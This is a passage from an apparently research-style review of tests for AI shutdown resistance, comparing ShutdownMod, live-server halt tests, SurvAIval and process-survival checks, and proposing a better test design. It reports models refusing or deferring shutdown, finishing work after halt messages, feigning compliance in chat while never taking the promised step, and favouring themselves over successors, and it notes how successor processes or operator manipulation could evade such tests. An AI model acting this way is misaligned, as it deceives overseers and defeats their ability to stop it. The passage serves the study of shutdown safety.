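This is good evidence against a fixed drive to survive in those three models. It doesn't show whether models resist when a task conflicts with a shutdown and their instructions don't rank the two, and operators can't foresee every such conflict. If the instructions put allowing the shutdown first, a model that only pursues its instructions no longer gains by resisting, so the clearer wording may have removed the incentive to resist along with the confusion. Thorstad also notes that nothing in the original task could cause significant harm, which limits what the task can show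 about catastrophes.

### Shutdown requests inserted into recorded work

ShutdownMod covers a wider range of work. Biyani and colleagues took recordings of coding agents, cut each one at a random point, inserted a shutdown request and let a model respond. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The design combined seven models, 50 tasks from each source, six versions of the request and ten cut points, for a planned total of 63,000 trials.

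A model could reply TERMINATE, DEFER or REJECT. Since an outsider might plant a fake stop request, the model could also reply VALIDATE to have the request's digital signature checked. TERMINATE counted as stopping, with or without the check. DEFER, REJECT and attempts to continue the task counted as non-compliance.

Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest overall rate in any one setting, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, and its rate there reached 27.5% when the request cited a production emergency. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting.

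Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In those runs they counted a reply that neither stopped nor continued the task as non-compliance, but in the main runs they put it in a separate category, so the results aren't directly comparable with the headline rates. The last two columns below remove this difference by counting every Terminal-Bench reply that didn't register a stop.

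| Model | Non-compliance, with check | No stop, with check | No stop, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped less often without the check. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because a fifth of its replies in the main runs fit neither category. On SWE-bench, removing the check raised the rate for every model except Grok, which stayed at 0%.

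A model should not obey every request to stop. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding a stop request in a file or query result that the model read during its work, where the right response was to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such runs, and Qwen stopped in none. Gemini's good record on genuine requests may therefore partly reflect a tendency to stop regardless of who asks.

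Another AI model sorted the explanations that non-compliant models gave in the main runs. The most informative categories were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
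| Agrees to stop, but replies DEFER | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |

Only the third and fourth rows look much like a wish to keep working. The last row looks more like a misunderstanding of the options. Kimi treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Suspicion that the request was fake can't explain every case, because about 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

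ShutdownMod measures whether a model is willing to stop. The test software blocked every task command in all three settings, and there was no live process to end. Biyani and colleagues accept that a reply of TERMINATE doesn't establish a lasting shutdown. If the outcome variable is the code the agent was working on, the model was disabled throughout the test, because nothing it replied could change that code.

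### Tests with live commands and simulated tools

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a message to halt while they were doing real work on a server, checking disk space, memory and load. An agent counted as stopped only if it issued no further commands. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, never stopped in 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the message.

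In half of those trials the message appeared in a command's output, and neither model mentioned it. In the other half it appeared in the conversation, and the models always acknowledged it but finished the job anyway. GPT-4o-mini did withdraw in all 20 trials of a separate test in which a login banner told automated agents to keep out, so its difficulty seems to be with stopping work it has already started. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped more often on the same server task, in 16 of 20 trials.

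Munirathinam then added software that ends the agent's loop of actions as soon as a halt message appears. The software stopped six models in all 120 trials, as its design guarantees, while the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) covers a broader range of behaviour. It tests 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, hand its work to a replacement or give up access. It defines self-preservation as preventing, delaying or reversing the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Two language models judged the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules checked a log of its tool use for the required step.

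The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, and the required outcome didn't happen in 70% of those. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the log showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken. A test based only on the agent's replies would miss these cases.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in Zhang and colleagues' test, at 64%, but its non-compliance in the main ShutdownMod runs never exceeded 1.1% in any setting. ShutdownMod gives the agent a plain order, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave the decision to the agent, often under pressures such as a threat of deletion with nobody reviewing its actions. They also count arguing or stalling as resistance. So it makes little sense to quote a single "shutdown resistance rate" for a model without describing the test.

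### Which part of shutdown each test checks

Carey and Everitt's model separates an agent's decision to obey, D₂, from S, which records whether the agent and its successors have really stopped.

| Test | Counts as stopping | Counts as resistance | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Answering no later problems | Answering a later problem | S, for the model's own run only |
| ShutdownMod | Replying TERMINATE | Deferring, refusing or trying to continue | D₂ |
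| Server check | Issuing no further commands | Issuing any further command | D₂ |
| SurvAIval | The required step appears in the log | Preventing, delaying or reversing the outcome | D₂ and a simulated S |

*KillBench*, a benchmark for stopping malicious web agents, also falls under D₂. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which introduces the benchmark, counts an agent as halted if it issues a stop action or keeps refusing to continue when prompted repeatedly.

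ShutdownMod inserts a shutdown request regardless of what is happening in the recording, which resembles the intervention do(H = 0) in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. But obedience requires S = 0 with certainty, and a reply can't establish that. The test also leaves out the agent's earlier decision, D₁, which may influence whether the operator requests shutdown at all. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant.

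Counting commands can also penalize a safe shutdown. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt messages lets an agent take the smallest step needed to leave things safe, but the test counts any further command as a failure. That hardly matters for a health check that only reads data, but it would be the wrong rule for an agent holding a steel beam in the air, which may need another command to lower it safely.

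None of these tests directly applies the definition of disabled, which compares what happens under different commands after the shutdown. Munirathinam's software comes closest to disabling a system in that sense. Once the software ends the loop, the model can't use the tools in that loop, whatever it would have decided next. But the software doesn't affect anything running outside the loop.

### What keeps running

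None of the tests above checks whether processes, copies or scheduled jobs remain after the agent shuts down. ShutdownMod executes no task commands, the server check allows only commands that read data, and the tools in SurvAIval are simulated. An agent that had already started a successor could therefore pass by replying TERMINATE.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three coding tools could stop their background tasks, using the computer's list of running processes to check. In one tool, the stop command reported success and removed the task from the tool's own list, but the process kept running in all five trials. Another tool stopped its task properly, and the third had no stop command. A scheduled task could also survive when a session was resumed, although it didn't run during the test.

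These results concern the software around the model, so they are not evidence that any model is motivated to keep running. They show why testers shouldn't rely on a message that the shutdown succeeded. A model that doesn't resist shutdown could still leave the depot in SUCCESSOR.

A test for loss of influence would have to measure what happens in the agent's surroundings. It could work like this:

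1. Let the agent work in a sealed copy of a real system, where it can start processes, schedule jobs and pass work to other agents.
2. Shut it down partway through and save the state of the whole system.
3. Restart from that saved state many times, issuing different commands in the agent's name. If the outcome variable's distribution changes by more than the tolerance, the agent is not disabled.
4. Look for anything else that is still changing, and compare it with a copy of the system in which the agent never worked. This would reveal successors that ignore the agent's later commands.
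5. Run the system's clock forward so that scheduled jobs come due.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes that terminating an agent should cancel its outstanding tool requests, close its sessions and revoke its tokens, the credentials that let it or its delegates use other services. If a request can't be cancelled, the system should record how to repair or limit its effects. A shutdown test could check for these steps.

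Testers would also need many trials. If nothing survived in 100 independent shutdowns, the true rate of survival could still be about 3%.

### Does resistance show an incentive?

A resistance rate measures a model's tendency to resist shutdown. A model can have this tendency without having a shutdown incentive, which is the difference between two values. In an experiment described in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on written answers that treat an AI's continued operation as worth preserving. The models then argued for their own preservation in new scenarios. Because the training data consisted of single replies, the models could learn to talk this way by imitation, without ever gaining anything by staying on.

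Models may also protect other systems. University of California researchers who studied this behaviour suggest that it may reflect a general aversion to harming other agents (reported in Fortune, 2026). Such an aversion could make a model resist a shutdown even if it placed no value on its own survival.

Some learning algorithms also don't act on an incentive to avoid being overridden, even when they have one. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model must choose between KEEP and STOP, and says that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation objective or motive.

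Changing what the agent stands to lose gives better evidence of an incentive. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with a restriction on the agent, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. A restricted agent can usually still do something, so one would expect this drop if agents respond to the value of the condition they end up in. But Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a warning of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a rule-breaking shortcut.

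Migliarini and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same software upgrade both as the system being replaced and as its replacement. The models' verdicts were inconsistent between the two roles, and they favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better. An agent that cared only about the work would accept any better successor, so concern for the task can't explain this bias.

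ShutdownMod provides weaker evidence. In the main runs, models complied most often when they were told in the request that the task had been cancelled, and so had little reason to finish it. But the six requests also differ in other ways, and without the signature check, models complied more often with a request from a human overseer.

Non-compliance also varied with the timing of the request. An agent that discounts later rewards and wants to finish its task has more to lose from being shut down near the end. Consistent with this, non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later requests suspicious.

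Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

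A more direct experiment, based on the depot example, would give a model the same task and the same shutdown request each time but vary what it learns will happen after the shutdown. In one version the work is abandoned, as in FROZEN. In another, a program continues it at 80% of the model's rate, and in a third, a backup finishes it equally well. If the model resists because it wants the work done, its resistance should fall from the first version to the second and disappear in the third. Deducting some of the model's reward when it resists would show how strong the incentive is. If the model resisted equally often in all three versions, testers would have to look for a cause other than the unfinished task.
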